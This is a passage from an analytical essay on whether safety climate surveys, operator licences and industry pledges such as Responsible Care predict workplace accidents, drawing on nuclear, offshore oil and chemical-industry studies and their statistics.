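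Climate would correlate less with injuries than with behaviour even if every answer were honest. Individual climate has a correlation of 0.49 with behaviour, and behaviour has a correlation of 0.31 with a better accident record. If climate affected accidents only through behaviour, its expected correlation with a better record would be 0.49 × 0.31, or 0.15. The pooled studies found 0.14. The extra step from behaviour to accidents, and the luck involved in it, could account for almost the whole drop.

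Official records can also miss injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit which suggested that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers hide more injuries where the safety climate is bad, the worst workplaces look safer than they are, and the true relationship between climate and injuries is stronger than the recorded one.

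### Injuries change the answers

An accident can lower scores on the next survey, so anyone using a survey as an early warning needs to know whether the low scores or the accident came first. Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that compared survey scores with earlier injuries from those that compared them with later injuries, and excluded studies in which the order was unclear.

In studies of groups, the climate score had a correlation of 0.29 with past injuries and 0.24 with later ones, so injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference "very small", and with 10 studies behind one figure and 11 behind the other, it could well be chance. Of the 53 results they collected, 42 concerned injuries that had happened before the survey. Among the studies of individual workers, 32 measured past injuries and only one,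 of 49 workers, measured later ones.

An insurer can't treat a backward-looking correlation as a forecast. Suppose that a factory has a dangerous machine, which injures people every year and lowers the survey score every year. The score will then predict next year's injuries, but the insurer could have made the same prediction from last year's. What the survey adds is the correlation between score and later injuries among workplaces with the same past record, which is

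(f − ps) / √((1 − p²)(1 − s²))

Here f is the correlation between the score and later injuries, p is the correlation between the score and past injuries, and s is the correlation between one year's injury record and the next. If the score only reflected past injuries, its correlation with later injuries would be ps, so the formula subtracts ps from f and rescales the remainder. With f = 0.24 and p = 0.29 from Beus and colleagues, and an assumed s of 0.5, the result is about 0.11. An insurer could then explain 25% of the variation in this year's injuries using last year's record alone, and 26% by adding the survey. If injury records were more stable, with s at about 0.83, the survey would add nothing.

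These sums are only illustrative, because f and p come from different sets of studies and s is a guess. They show that a survey may be less useful than its headline correlation suggests in a young company that has not yet had an accident. If no company in a comparison has had one, past accidents can't explain differences in their scores, leaving only the correlation of 0.11. By the earlier calculation, about 54% of low scorers would then fall in the worse half on safety, compared with 58% for a correlation of 0.24. A survey is more useful where the employer hides its injuries, since the staff may know about them when the insurer does not.

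An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (2006), found a different pattern. According to Beus and colleagues, its correlation between climate and injuries was 0.22 in retrospective studies, which compare a survey with earlier injuries, and 0.33 in prospective studies, which compare it with later ones. The higher prospective figure suggests that climate predicts injuries, but the retrospective average could have been pulled down because the meta-analysis combined studies of individuals with studies of groups. Correlations are weaker for individuals, and most of the retrospective results that Beus and colleagues collected concern individuals, so Clarke's may have had a similar mixture. Both meta-analyses found that a better climate goes with fewer later injuries, with a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3.

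Studies that counted injuries over a longer period after the safety climate survey found weaker correlations, and the length of the period accounted for 39% of the differences between studies. New equipment, new managers or a merger can make an old score irrelevant. Beus and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation varies widely between workplaces, from −0.18 to 0.65.

Some safety climate survey questions predict injuries better than others. Workers' belief that management is committed to safety correlated at 0.30 with fewer later injuries, and it was the only topic for which the relationship seemed to hold across settings. Favourable views of safety procedures were, if anything, associated with more injuries, though that result comes from four studies and could be chance. Employees answer after seeing what managers do when work falls behind, and none of these studies tested the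 company's own statements, so the result for management commitment does not show that a company's public pledges predict safety.

Many surveys also ask how dangerous the job is. These questions strengthened the correlation with past injuries, but misleadingly, because police officers and offshore oil workers face hazards that have little to do with how seriously their managers take safety. An outsider who uses such a survey to compare an oil rig with an office is partly measuring how hazardous the work is.

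Safety climate was a weaker predictor of the more serious injuries, which an outsider might most want to predict. In studies that counted only injuries needing more than first aid, the observed correlation between climate and later injuries was 0.08, compared with 0.24 in studies that also counted minor injuries. The lower figure comes from only two studies, with 50 groups between them, so the difference may not be real. Even a broken arm is far less serious than an explosion, and the oil industry has found that injury rates can be a poor guide to major accidents.

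Large surveys published in 2024 have the same timing problem. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury in the Korean working population* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 5,512 workers. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an injury were 2.2 times as high among workers who described an unfavourable climate. But only 77 workers had been injured, 2.0% of those in unfavourable climates and about 1.1% of those in favourable ones, which amounts to a correlation of roughly 0.04. Workers also reported their injuries from the previous 12 months in the same questionnaire that asked about climate, so the injuries may have shaped their answers.

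The Korean survey also found more injuries in workplaces that had a safety organisation. The most likely explanation is that dangerous workplaces set them up more often. If so, an outsider who took having one as a sign of safety would have been misled.

*An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes in two convenience samples of US fire departments* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) averaged the answers within each department, so one person's mood mattered less. In the first of two survey waves, with about 17,600 people in the injury analysis, each extra point out of 100 for supervisors' support for safety was associated with 5% lower odds of injury, and each extra point for management's commitment with 2% lower odds. A ten-point difference in supervisors' support would mean odds about 40% lower. But these injuries, too, had happened in the 12 months before the survey.

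### What happens when employers intervene

A better test of causes is to change something in the workplace and count the accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviews 100 studies of 120 such interventions. Sixteen studies were randomised trials, another 30 compared a changed workplace with an unchanged one, and the rest tracked accidents over time. The searches ended in July 2015, so the review does not cover later experiments.

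Measures aimed at groups or organisations reduced accidents more than measures aimed at individuals. Physical training had no effect on accidents, and safety training was ineffective unless the employer combined it with other measures. Attempts to improve the safety climate, for example by coaching managers to talk about safety more often, had modest effects over short periods. More intensive discussions with staff had a strong effect over a somewhat longer period, though the evidence for this was limited. In their main findings, Dyreborg and colleagues report an effect for climate programmes but do not report one for attempts to change the deeper assumptions of a safety culture.

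The finding on training seems to conflict with the strong correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour. This may be partly because the correlation is inflated, since workers mostly reported both their own knowledge and their own behaviour. It may also be partly because the training was too general. Dyreborg and colleagues observe that the less effective programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury at once instead of addressing particular hazards. The instruction that came with midwives' licences, by contrast, covered a few specific precautions.

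The most effective measures were engineering controls, such as machine guards or the removal of a hazardous substance, especially when nobody had to choose to use them. A guard that stops a blade protects even a careless, unqualified worker in a badly run factory. Neither a credential nor a climate survey shows whether the guard is there, so an outsider who can inspect the protections directly should probably give them more weight than credentials or survey results.

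Legislation also reduced accidents, though by less, and enforcement had smaller but more consistent effects. Small effects can still prevent many injuries when a law covers a whole industry. Dyreborg and colleagues judged the evidence for voluntary arrangements, such as audits and certification systems for employers, to be limited or insufficient.

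## Nuclear power: a survey of 63 American plant sites

American nuclear plants record injuries, emergency shutdowns, lost production and chemical impurities, and government inspectors report what they find on site. These records allow a broader test of safety surveys than injury records alone, but researchers were slow to use them. *A Literature Review of Safety Culture* (Cole, Stevens-Adams and Wenner, 2013) called the link between safety culture and performance "tenuous at best", partly because few studies had measured both. A year later, Morrow and colleagues published a comparison of the two covering nearly every nuclear plant in the United States.

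### How the study worked

Stephanie Morrow and Valerie Barnes worked for the NRC, which regulates the plants. Kenneth Koves worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the safety body the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Their jobs gave them access to data that outsiders rarely see, but both employers had reason to welcome a positive result. INPO had published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004, and the NRC was drafting a policy statement on safety culture when the survey took place. INPO also owns the survey data, which makes it harder for others to check the analysis.

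In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people from each site to take part. Of the 6,333 invited, 48% replied, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The survey covered 63 of the 65 sites. One of the other two asked to be left out because it was preparing for a review of its organisation, and the researchers missed the other by mistake.

Staff rated how much they agreed with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers kept 60 of the original 110 statements and sorted them into nine factors: management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, communication, personal responsibility, the priority of safety, and training quality. Most of the statements describe conditions at the plant, so the survey mainly measured safety climate, although Morrow and colleagues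 call it safety culture. The average score was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree".

The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance for 2010 and for 2011. Only the 2011 figures test whether the scores predict performance, because the 2010 figures include events from before the survey. The table shows six of the 11 measures. As before, a positive number means a better score went with a better outcome.

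| Outcome | Correlation with overall survey score, 2010 | Correlation with overall survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Staff allegations to the regulator | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Human error rate | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Chemical impurities | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Industrial accidents | −0.01 | 0.25 |

Across all 11 measures, the correlation with the overall survey score averages 0.26 for 2010 and 0.27 for 2011, within the expected range of 0.20 to 0.30. Six of the 11 correlations were statistically significant in 2010 and seven in 2011. These results do not support Morrow and colleagues' statement that the survey was more strongly related to performance in the same year than in the next. The survey seems to have predicted performance about as well a year later.

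A correlation of 0.27 is modest. If the figures were normally distributed, about 59% of the lower-scoring sites would go on to have a worse-than-average record of shutdowns. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.49.

Industrial accidents were the only outcome with no significant correlation in either year, and Morrow and colleagues suggest that accident rates may be less relevant to a plant's safety culture. This suggestion relies too heavily on a small difference between correlations. The 2011 correlation for accidents was 0.25, just short of significance, while a correlation of 0.26 for persistent problems that inspectors had identified was just significant.

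### What people believe and what they see at work

Personal responsibility is the factor closest to a stated individual ethos. It includes the statement "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Its average score of 6.54 was the highest of the nine factors, but it was the least useful indicator of performance. Only 4 of its 22 correlations with performance were significant, and they averaged about 0.10.

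One reason is that nearly everybody agreed with the statements, perhaps because, as Morrow and colleagues suggest, people judge their own attitudes to safety more favourably than those of their colleagues or employer. This left little variation between sites, which the study's analysis of variance measures. It reports a statistic, F, which is about 1 if sites differ no more than random samples from one workforce would. The share of the variation in site averages that reflects real differences between sites is then roughly

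1 − 1/F

For the overall score, F was 3.71, so about 73% of the variation was real. For personal responsibility, F was 1.42, so only about 30% was real and the rest was sampling noise. Noise reduces a correlation in proportion to the square root of the real share. If personal responsibility were as closely related to performance as the overall score is, noise would reduce its average correlation from 0.26 to about 0.17. Its actual average correlation was lower than that, but the difference could be due to chance.

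Questioning attitude did much better. Fourteen of its 22 correlations were significant, and only decision-making had more, with 15. One of its statements was "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety". This is almost the same virtue as in the statement about personal responsibility, but the wording is about what happens at the plant rather than what people believe they ought to do. Sites with a stronger questioning attitude had fewer allegations to the regulator in both years, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.48. Staff may take fewer complaints to the regulator when they expect their own managers to deal with them.

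The results for training are more erratic. In 2010, sites where staff rated their training highly had fewer unplanned shutdowns. The correlation was 0.46, the strongest of any factor with shutdowns, but it fell to 0.09 in 2011. Over the same period, the correlation between training ratings and less lost production rose from 0.13 to 0.44, even though shutdowns are one cause of lost production.

Luck probably accounts for much of this. Sites averaged about one unplanned shutdown for every 7,000 hours of reactor operation in 2010. If shutdowns occur at random, a reactor with that average rate will have none in about a third of 7,000-hour periods and two or more in over a quarter. With 63 sites, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.24 to 0.64 for the 2010 correlation and −0.16 to 0.33 for the 2011 one. The intervals overlap, so the true relationship may have been moderate in both years.

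These ratings are also a poor substitute for data on qualifications. They come from staff responses to three statements, including one that training at the site gave people the knowledge they needed for their jobs. Staff can be satisfied with an easy course, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with examination results.

### How much weight the result can bear

The overall score and the nine factors were each correlated with 11 outcomes in each of two years, giving 220 correlations. If the survey had no relation to performance, about 11 would be significant by chance. Nearly 100 were significant, and only ten were in the wrong direction. However, the correlations are not independent. Management commitment, for example, had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score, so its results largely repeat those of the overall score. The pattern as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance,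 but the ranking of individual factors could well change in another sample.

Morrow and colleagues also tried to predict each outcome from all nine factors at once. They report that the factors explained 48% of the variation in allegations in 2011 and 20% of the variation in shutdowns. Such figures flatter the survey, because nine predictors of pure noise would be expected to explain about 15% of the variation among 63 sites. The usual correction is

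adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

where R² is the share of variation explained, n is the number of sites and k the number of predictors. After this correction, the factors explain 39% of the variation in allegations, 15% for chemical impurities and only 6% for shutdowns. For six of the 11 outcomes in 2011, the adjusted figure is 4% or less.

The adjusted models estimate too much from only 63 sites, so they are weak evidence against the survey. Their predictors overlap so heavily that the models cannot reliably separate the contribution of each. In the model for allegations, for instance, sites where staff said safety had a higher priority appear to have more allegations once the other factors are held constant. The simple correlations with the overall score are easier to trust.

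A more serious concern is that some of the outcomes partly measure culture. NRC inspectors decide whether to attribute a fault to wider problems, such as careless work or a failure to correct known defects, using categories meant to reveal such problems. Allegations also partly measure culture, and an earlier study for the NRC, *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, used them to measure whether staff felt free to raise concerns. The survey may therefore correlate with these outcomes only because both measure culture.

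Inspectors' opinions do not seem to have created the link between the survey and the outcomes. If they explained the whole result, the correlations should have been weaker for outcomes that need less human judgement, but they were slightly stronger. The 2011 correlations average 0.32 for shutdowns, impurities, lost production and industrial accidents, and 0.23 for the five outcomes that depend at least partly on inspectors' findings. The difference is too small to mean much.

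The study provides weaker evidence about causes. It used one survey, followed performance for only one further year, and did not adjust for a plant's age, design or owner. It also did not test whether the survey helped predict performance once the previous year's record was known, but the formula used earlier for injuries allows a rough estimate. If the correlation between one year's shutdown record and the next were 0.5, the survey's correlation with later shutdowns, among sites with the same past record, would be about 0.11. If the year-to-year correlation were 0.2, it would be about 0.21. For allegations, which the survey predicted better in 2011 than in 2010, the figure would be about 0.30 even if the year-to-year correlation were 0.5.

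A later study by Davyda Hammond and colleagues, reprinted in King and Hammond's *Interpretive Guide* (2023), does little to settle the matter. The researchers studied a contractor that manages 177 underground tanks of radioactive and chemical waste at Hanford in Washington state. They compared four culture factors from staff surveys in 2017 and 2020 with 29 indicators, including injuries, contamination and the time taken to resolve problems. Only 6% of the correlations with monthly data and 2% of those with quarterly data were significant, about what chance would produce.

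Further analysis found more links, some in the wrong direction. In the monthly data for 2020, for example, better scores for leadership and communication coincided with more unexpected events, such as equipment failures. Hammond and colleagues suggest that senior managers' visits may distract workers, or that trust in leaders may make them complacent. Both are possible, but the statistics are too fragile to need explaining. Some of the strongest results for 2017 come from models that fitted five parameters to seven quarters of data, which can produce a nearly perfect fit by chance. The article also does not explain how the survey, taken once in each period, was matched with monthly performance figures.

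The study neither confirms nor refutes the finding from the 63 sites. It followed one organisation over time, whereas Morrow and colleagues compared many. A contractor's scores may also change too little in three years to predict anything. This contractor's overall score improved significantly, but the four factors rose by only 0.4% to 2.3%.

Other surveys may be less reliable than either of these. The U.S. Department of Energy (2020) found that all the organisations it assessed relied mainly on surveys to measure improvements in safety culture, but only three could show that their surveys were valid and reliable. When assessors asked people what safety culture meant to them, most talked about worker safety. A high score may therefore reflect satisfaction with workplace protections more than confidence in how the site controls radioactive material.

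### Managers give higher marks than workers

A survey's result also depends on who answers it. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry about Safety Culture* (Miller, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) combined 23 evaluations of American organisations that did nuclear work between 2012 and 2017. Of the organisations' roughly 32,000 employees, 21,059 completed the survey, including 4,536 managers and supervisors. With rare exceptions, managers had a more favourable view of safety culture than the people who worked for them. Miller and colleagues concluded that an evaluator should expect this gap everywhere and ask only how large it is.

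The study did not test whether managers or workers were right. Managers may know about reviews and investments that workers never see, but workers are more likely to know whether people follow a procedure on a night shift, or what happens to somebody who complains. In one focus group, a worker described a manager who told discontented staff that McDonald's was hiring. That manager might still have rated the organisation highly for respect.

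The gap matters to anybody who judges an organisation by its public statements, because managers usually write or approve them. Even sincere managers are likely to give a rosier account than their staff. A survey can have the same bias if too many managers answer it, so an outsider should ask for the two groups' scores separately.

Miller and colleagues also found that a single factor, made up of managers' decisions, their behaviour and the systems they ran, accounted for 75% of the variation that the questions had in common. Personal accountability accounted for 14%. These figures fit the results from the 63 sites, where staff differed little in how responsible they said they felt. They do not show that better management prevents accidents, because the study did not compare the scores with safety records.

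### Licensed operators and the Davis-Besse reactor

Operators of American reactors hold one of the more demanding licences in any industry. Under NRC rules, only licence holders and supervised trainees may operate the controls. Candidates must complete training, pass medical and written examinations, and show in an operating test that they can run the plant and respond to faults. People who direct other operators need a senior licence.

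The licence covers a particular plant and lasts for six years. Holders must keep training, take an operating test every year and sit another written examination at least every two years. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence. Licensing therefore combines selection, training and discipline, and reserves certain tasks for qualified people. According to the *Safety Culture Educational Resource*, the NRC also said in a 1989 policy statement that operators and plant managers should conduct themselves professionally.

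Morrow's study cannot show whether these licences predict safety better than culture does, because every control room has licensed operators and the licence does not vary between sites. Only about 16% of the survey's respondents worked in operations, and many of them would not have held a licence.

A fairer comparison would use measures that vary between plants, such as operators' examination scores, the share of senior managers who have held a licence, or how often operators overrule a production target. Researchers could then test whether these measures predicted shutdowns among plants with similar survey scores, and whether survey scores still predicted shutdowns among plants that were similar on these measures.

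The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows that licensed operators are not enough. In March 2002, as Cole and colleagues recount, maintenance workers found that boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than 6 inches of carbon steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's leaders knew that the acid could cause such damage, because another American plant had reported the problem in 1987, but inspections missed the corrosion as it spread. The plant stayed shut for two years, and its operator, FirstEnergy, paid more than $33 million in fines and a settlement.

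The operators' licences were largely irrelevant because they tested the ability to run a reactor, and the danger came from slow corrosion on top of the vessel, which operators could not see from the control room. Finding it depended on the people who inspected and maintained the plant and on the managers who decided how thorough that work would be. Even a credential with a strict examination offers little protection against a failure outside its holder's work.

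There is also evidence of a weak culture, although most of it dates from after the discovery. FirstEnergy agreed to an independent assessment as part of its plan to restart the reactor. Consultants from Performance, Safety, and Health Associates visited in February 2003, nearly a year after the discovery, and surveyed staff, observed work and interviewed 88 people. Their report, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), acknowledged that managers had written new safety policies and set up several ways to communicate the value of safety. It nevertheless concluded that none of the five characteristics of a good safety culture was yet clearly evident. Staff recognised safety as a value but did not understand or accept it consistently, and their values and attitudes still differed from management's. The plant's stated safety culture had improved faster than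 its working habits.

The consultants knew what had happened, which may have biased their judgement, and they could not measure the culture as it had been before 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), which campaigns on nuclear safety, makes the stronger claim that managers caused severe safety problems at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut by ignoring workers or retaliating against them. This is plausible, but both plants became well known because something went wrong. Testing how well a weak culture predicts such failures would also require counting the plants where staff were equally afraid to speak and no serious problem followed.

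The Davis-Besse consultants had good reason to use interviews and observation as well as a questionnaire. *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (Branch and Olson, 2011), written for the NRC, concluded that some of the most powerful parts of a culture are assumptions that people do not reliably report. The NRC also has a procedure for making its own assessment of a plant's safety culture. Its inspectors examine whether the plant's policies, programmes and processes give nuclear safety the attention it needs, rather than relying only on the plant's own declarations.

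## Oil and chemicals: safety surveys and pledges before accidents

None of the 63 nuclear sites had a major accident during the study period, so the study could only test whether a survey predicts lesser failures. Oil companies have had major accidents on installations where the crew had recently answered questions about safety. The chemical industry provides a test of public pledges, because more than a hundred American companies signed the same pledge and most of their competitors did not.

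### The blowout on Snorre Alpha

In 2003, researchers surveyed the safety culture of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The year before, Norway had begun requiring oil companies to have a sound culture of health, safety and environmental protection. No earlier regulation had demanded this so directly, according to *HSE and Culture*, a guide from Havtil, the country's offshore regulator. In November 2004, the platform had a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of gas from a well. The gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite.

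The Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen later compared the survey, which staff had answered on a five-point scale, with the investigators' findings. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports that the survey's findings were roughly the reverse of what the investigators found on the platform. Antonsen concluded in 2009 that such surveys have little value for predicting accidents.

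*Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) uses the official investigations to reconstruct what went wrong. An inner liner covered holes in the well's steel casing. Statoil, the operator, wanted to pull out part of the liner and drill a new branch. In the original plan, a plug would have sealed the well off from the gas reservoir throughout the job. On 2 November the planners decided to perforate the plug first, without properly working out what this would mean when the crew pulled the liner away from the holes. When the crew did so, gas flooded the well and escaped through the drilling deck and the seabed.

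Safety questionnaires commonly ask whether people assess hazards before a job, whether they can raise concerns, and whether safety comes before production. For this job, the investigators' evidence pointed to a bad answer on all three:

- **Assessing hazards:** A meeting to discuss the risks slipped by eight days to 19 November. Work began that day, and the meeting never took place.
- **Raising concerns:** Employees made critical remarks about how the plan would keep the well under control, but these were suppressed.
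- **Putting safety first:** The leaders of the operations unit had made production the goal that set the standard for working practice.

The mismatch may have arisen because the survey asked the wrong people. The unit that planned the job was on land, and the drilling staff on the platform had little part in the planning. A crew can honestly report good habits on board without knowing how well planners ashore handle risk. The answers may also have been out of date. Statoil took over the platform from Norsk Hydro in 2003, and the drilling staff were moving to a new contractor while the unit planned the job.

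A favourable view of the crew may have been correct. Once gas began to escape, the platform manager took over decisions from the unit ashore. Company rules supported a full evacuation, but he kept about 35 people on board. They broke several safety rules to restore main power, and eventually stopped the flow. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit their experience, trust in one another's skills, regular emergency exercises and long familiarity with the platform. The manager's formal authority helped in the emergency, but he had not been running the programme that caused it.

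Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues repeated Antonsen's test on a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. In a safety culture survey covering 28 topics, 31 of the squadron's 76 members chose which of five descriptions of behaviour best matched their squadron on each topic. Such questions should be harder to answer with good intentions alone than questions about how much people agree with a statement. A few weeks later, in 2013, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The survey rated the squadron as very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in its approach to breaking rules, both of which the accident investigators identified as causes.

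The detailed answers were less reassuring than the rating. On one topic, 32% of respondents chose a description in which crews also broke rules for operational advantage. On another, 26% said crews could decide not to fly a risky training mission but never did. The researchers treated the most common answer as the squadron's culture, which can hide a worried minority. An outsider should therefore ask for the full distribution of answers.

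### Can one accident refute a survey?

Defenders of surveys can reply that even a useful statistical predictor will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that survey scores and safety records both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r. The probability that a platform with a safety record of y, in standard deviations from the average, had an above-average survey score is

Φ(ry / √(1 − r²))

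where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The formula works because platforms with record y have an average score of ry, and their scores vary around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The worst 1% of platforms have an average y of about −2.67. With r = 0.3, about 20% of them would have had above-average scores. A platform with a good survey and a terrible accident is thus quite compatible with a survey that works modestly well.

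Adding the helicopter squadron does not strengthen the evidence much, because nobody chose these cases at random. Cases in which survey results correctly pointed to danger would make less striking articles. The investigators also knew that something had gone wrong, as at Davis-Besse, and a platform without an accident might have had cancelled meetings too.

This reply defends the claim that better scores go with fewer accidents on average. It is a weaker answer to Antonsen's more specific point that the survey did not show where the weaknesses were. A company that uses a survey to decide what to fix needs it to show where its weaknesses are.

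### Deepwater Horizon and the injury record

Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that the contractor Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 its well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers. Transocean's crew had answered a safety survey weeks earlier. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, quote the results from the national commission that investigated the spill. About 46% of respondents felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt there were not always enough people to do the work safely.

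The value of the 46% as a warning depends on how crews on other rigs would have answered. Similar answers seem to be common offshore. Havtil reports a survey of the whole Norwegian continental shelf in which 40% of respondents agreed, fully or partly, that production takes priority over safety in practice. Another 29% agreed that accident reports are often "dressed up", and 19% that they sometimes broke safety rules to finish a job quickly. The questions were different, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the results show that workers will report unwelcome facts when asked about conduct, and that a high percentage alone does not identify which rig will explode.

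The rig also had a good record on personal injuries, but a company can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety. Personal safety means protecting individuals from hazards such as slips and falls, while process safety means keeping dangerous substances under control. Handrails and guards help with falls, but preventing an explosion requires controlling pressure and heat, and keeping flammable material away from anything that could ignite it.

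Process failures can also stay hidden for longer. A missing handrail soon hurts somebody, but a well can lose a barrier without any visible effect because it usually has several, such as steel casing, cement, heavy drilling fluid and valves. The holes in Snorre Alpha's casing dated from 1995 and added nothing to the injury count.

Suppose a well has three independent barriers and each is out of order 5% of the time. The chance that all three are out of order at once is 1 in 8,000. If poor maintenance raises each figure to 10%, that chance rises to 1 in 1,000, eight times as high, while the number of slips and falls may not change. Real barriers are often less independent, since one planning mistake can disable several at once. An outsider would learn more about this risk from the barriers' test records than from the injury rate.

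### Asking about the right hazard

If ordinary surveys miss process hazards, researchers can ask about those hazards directly. Payne et al. did this in a 2007 survey, in which 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer responded to 12 statements about process safety. Some statements came from a survey of BP's American refineries after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. The researchers compared each site's average answers with its record of environmental releases, fires or explosions, and property damage in the years before and after the survey.

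They concluded that process-safety climate works as both a leading and a lagging indicator, but the evidence for this is limited. The 12 statements were each compared with three types of incident at four grades of seriousness, giving 144 correlations with incidents in the year after the survey. Only five were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance.

All five involved two statements, one about routine housekeeping and one about whether problems are promptly corrected. Good housekeeping correlated with fewer minor fires and explosions in the following year (0.44) and fewer of the more serious environmental releases (0.42). Luck alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.44 in 144 attempts only about 5% of the time, so the link with housekeeping is probably real. But the researchers compared numbers of incidents without reporting any adjustment for site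 size, and large, old plants could have both more clutter and more fires.

Workers can judge housekeeping at a glance, which may explain why it predicted incidents better than statements about management systems did. An outside inspector can look at it too. The survey's closest measure of formal authority was the statement that operators may take corrective action, including shutting down, when a safety device fails. It had no correlation above 0.13 in either direction with later incidents. Payne and colleagues suggest that some statements failed to predict incidents because the sites differed too little on them. That does not explain the result for operators' powers, since sites differed more on that statement than on housekeeping. The power to shut down may matter mainly in rarer emergencies, but the study could not test this because incidents with more than $150,000 of damage were too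 rare to analyse.

### Who signs a pledge

The Responsible Care programme began in 1989 in response to the chemical industry's poor reputation, which had suffered badly after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made the programme a condition of membership. Companies accepted ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but let companies set their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

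King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the emissions one would expect from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry:

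expected emissions = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the facility's size, based on its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated separately for each branch and year. A facility that emitted more than this was dirty for its type.

Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer significant once the model controlled for lasting differences between companies. That version relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it.

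The finding about dirtier members is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people or firms that are least wanted. Suppose outsiders cannot see how each member behaves, so they give every member the same reputation, m. A company whose reputation would be q on its own gains m − q by joining, so the companies with the worst reputations gain most. A member that skips the promised work saves its cost, c, and faces an expected penalty of p × F, where p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. If F is close to zero, a member has no reason to do the work unless it pays for itself.

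The evidence only partly fit the model. Large companies, well-known ones and those that mainly made chemicals were also more likely to join, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies later left or that dirty ones rushed to join. They note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

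The pledge does seem to have helped the industry's reputation. One company's accident can harm others through the public reaction. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this spillover harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased once the programme existed. A pledge can therefore reassure outsiders without making its signatories cleaner, and the same could be true of AI companies' voluntary commitments.

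Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argued that King and Lenox had not fully accounted for which companies join. If dirty companies join because they find it hard to improve, slow progress among members is weak evidence about the programme itself. To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that join and those that don't, the researchers used pressures on a company's other plants. For example, a strict rule in New Jersey might make it cheaper for a company to join Responsible Care, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They analysed 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and still found no reduction in pollution per employee, while some versions of the analysis showed a 7% to 9% increase in toxic air pollution. Their final estimates, from a larger set of plants, showed an increase of about 15%.

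### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 chemical plants belonging to 1,867 companies over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. After they corrected for which companies joined, membership appeared to prevent 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

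The correction relies on another pollution rule. The law required companies that released a large share of especially hazardous air pollutants to install controls. Joining cost these companies less because they would have to meet part of the pledge anyway. The method works only if that share is related to accidents solely through joining. The researchers argue that chimney filters do not prevent explosions, and they adjusted for plant size, past inspections and other differences. But plants that handle the most hazardous chemicals may be more dangerous in ways these adjustments miss.

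The 69% estimate also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. That would require very strong adverse selection, and the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A second method compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 29%. This seems more plausible, although matching cannot account for unrecorded differences. The main analysis found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

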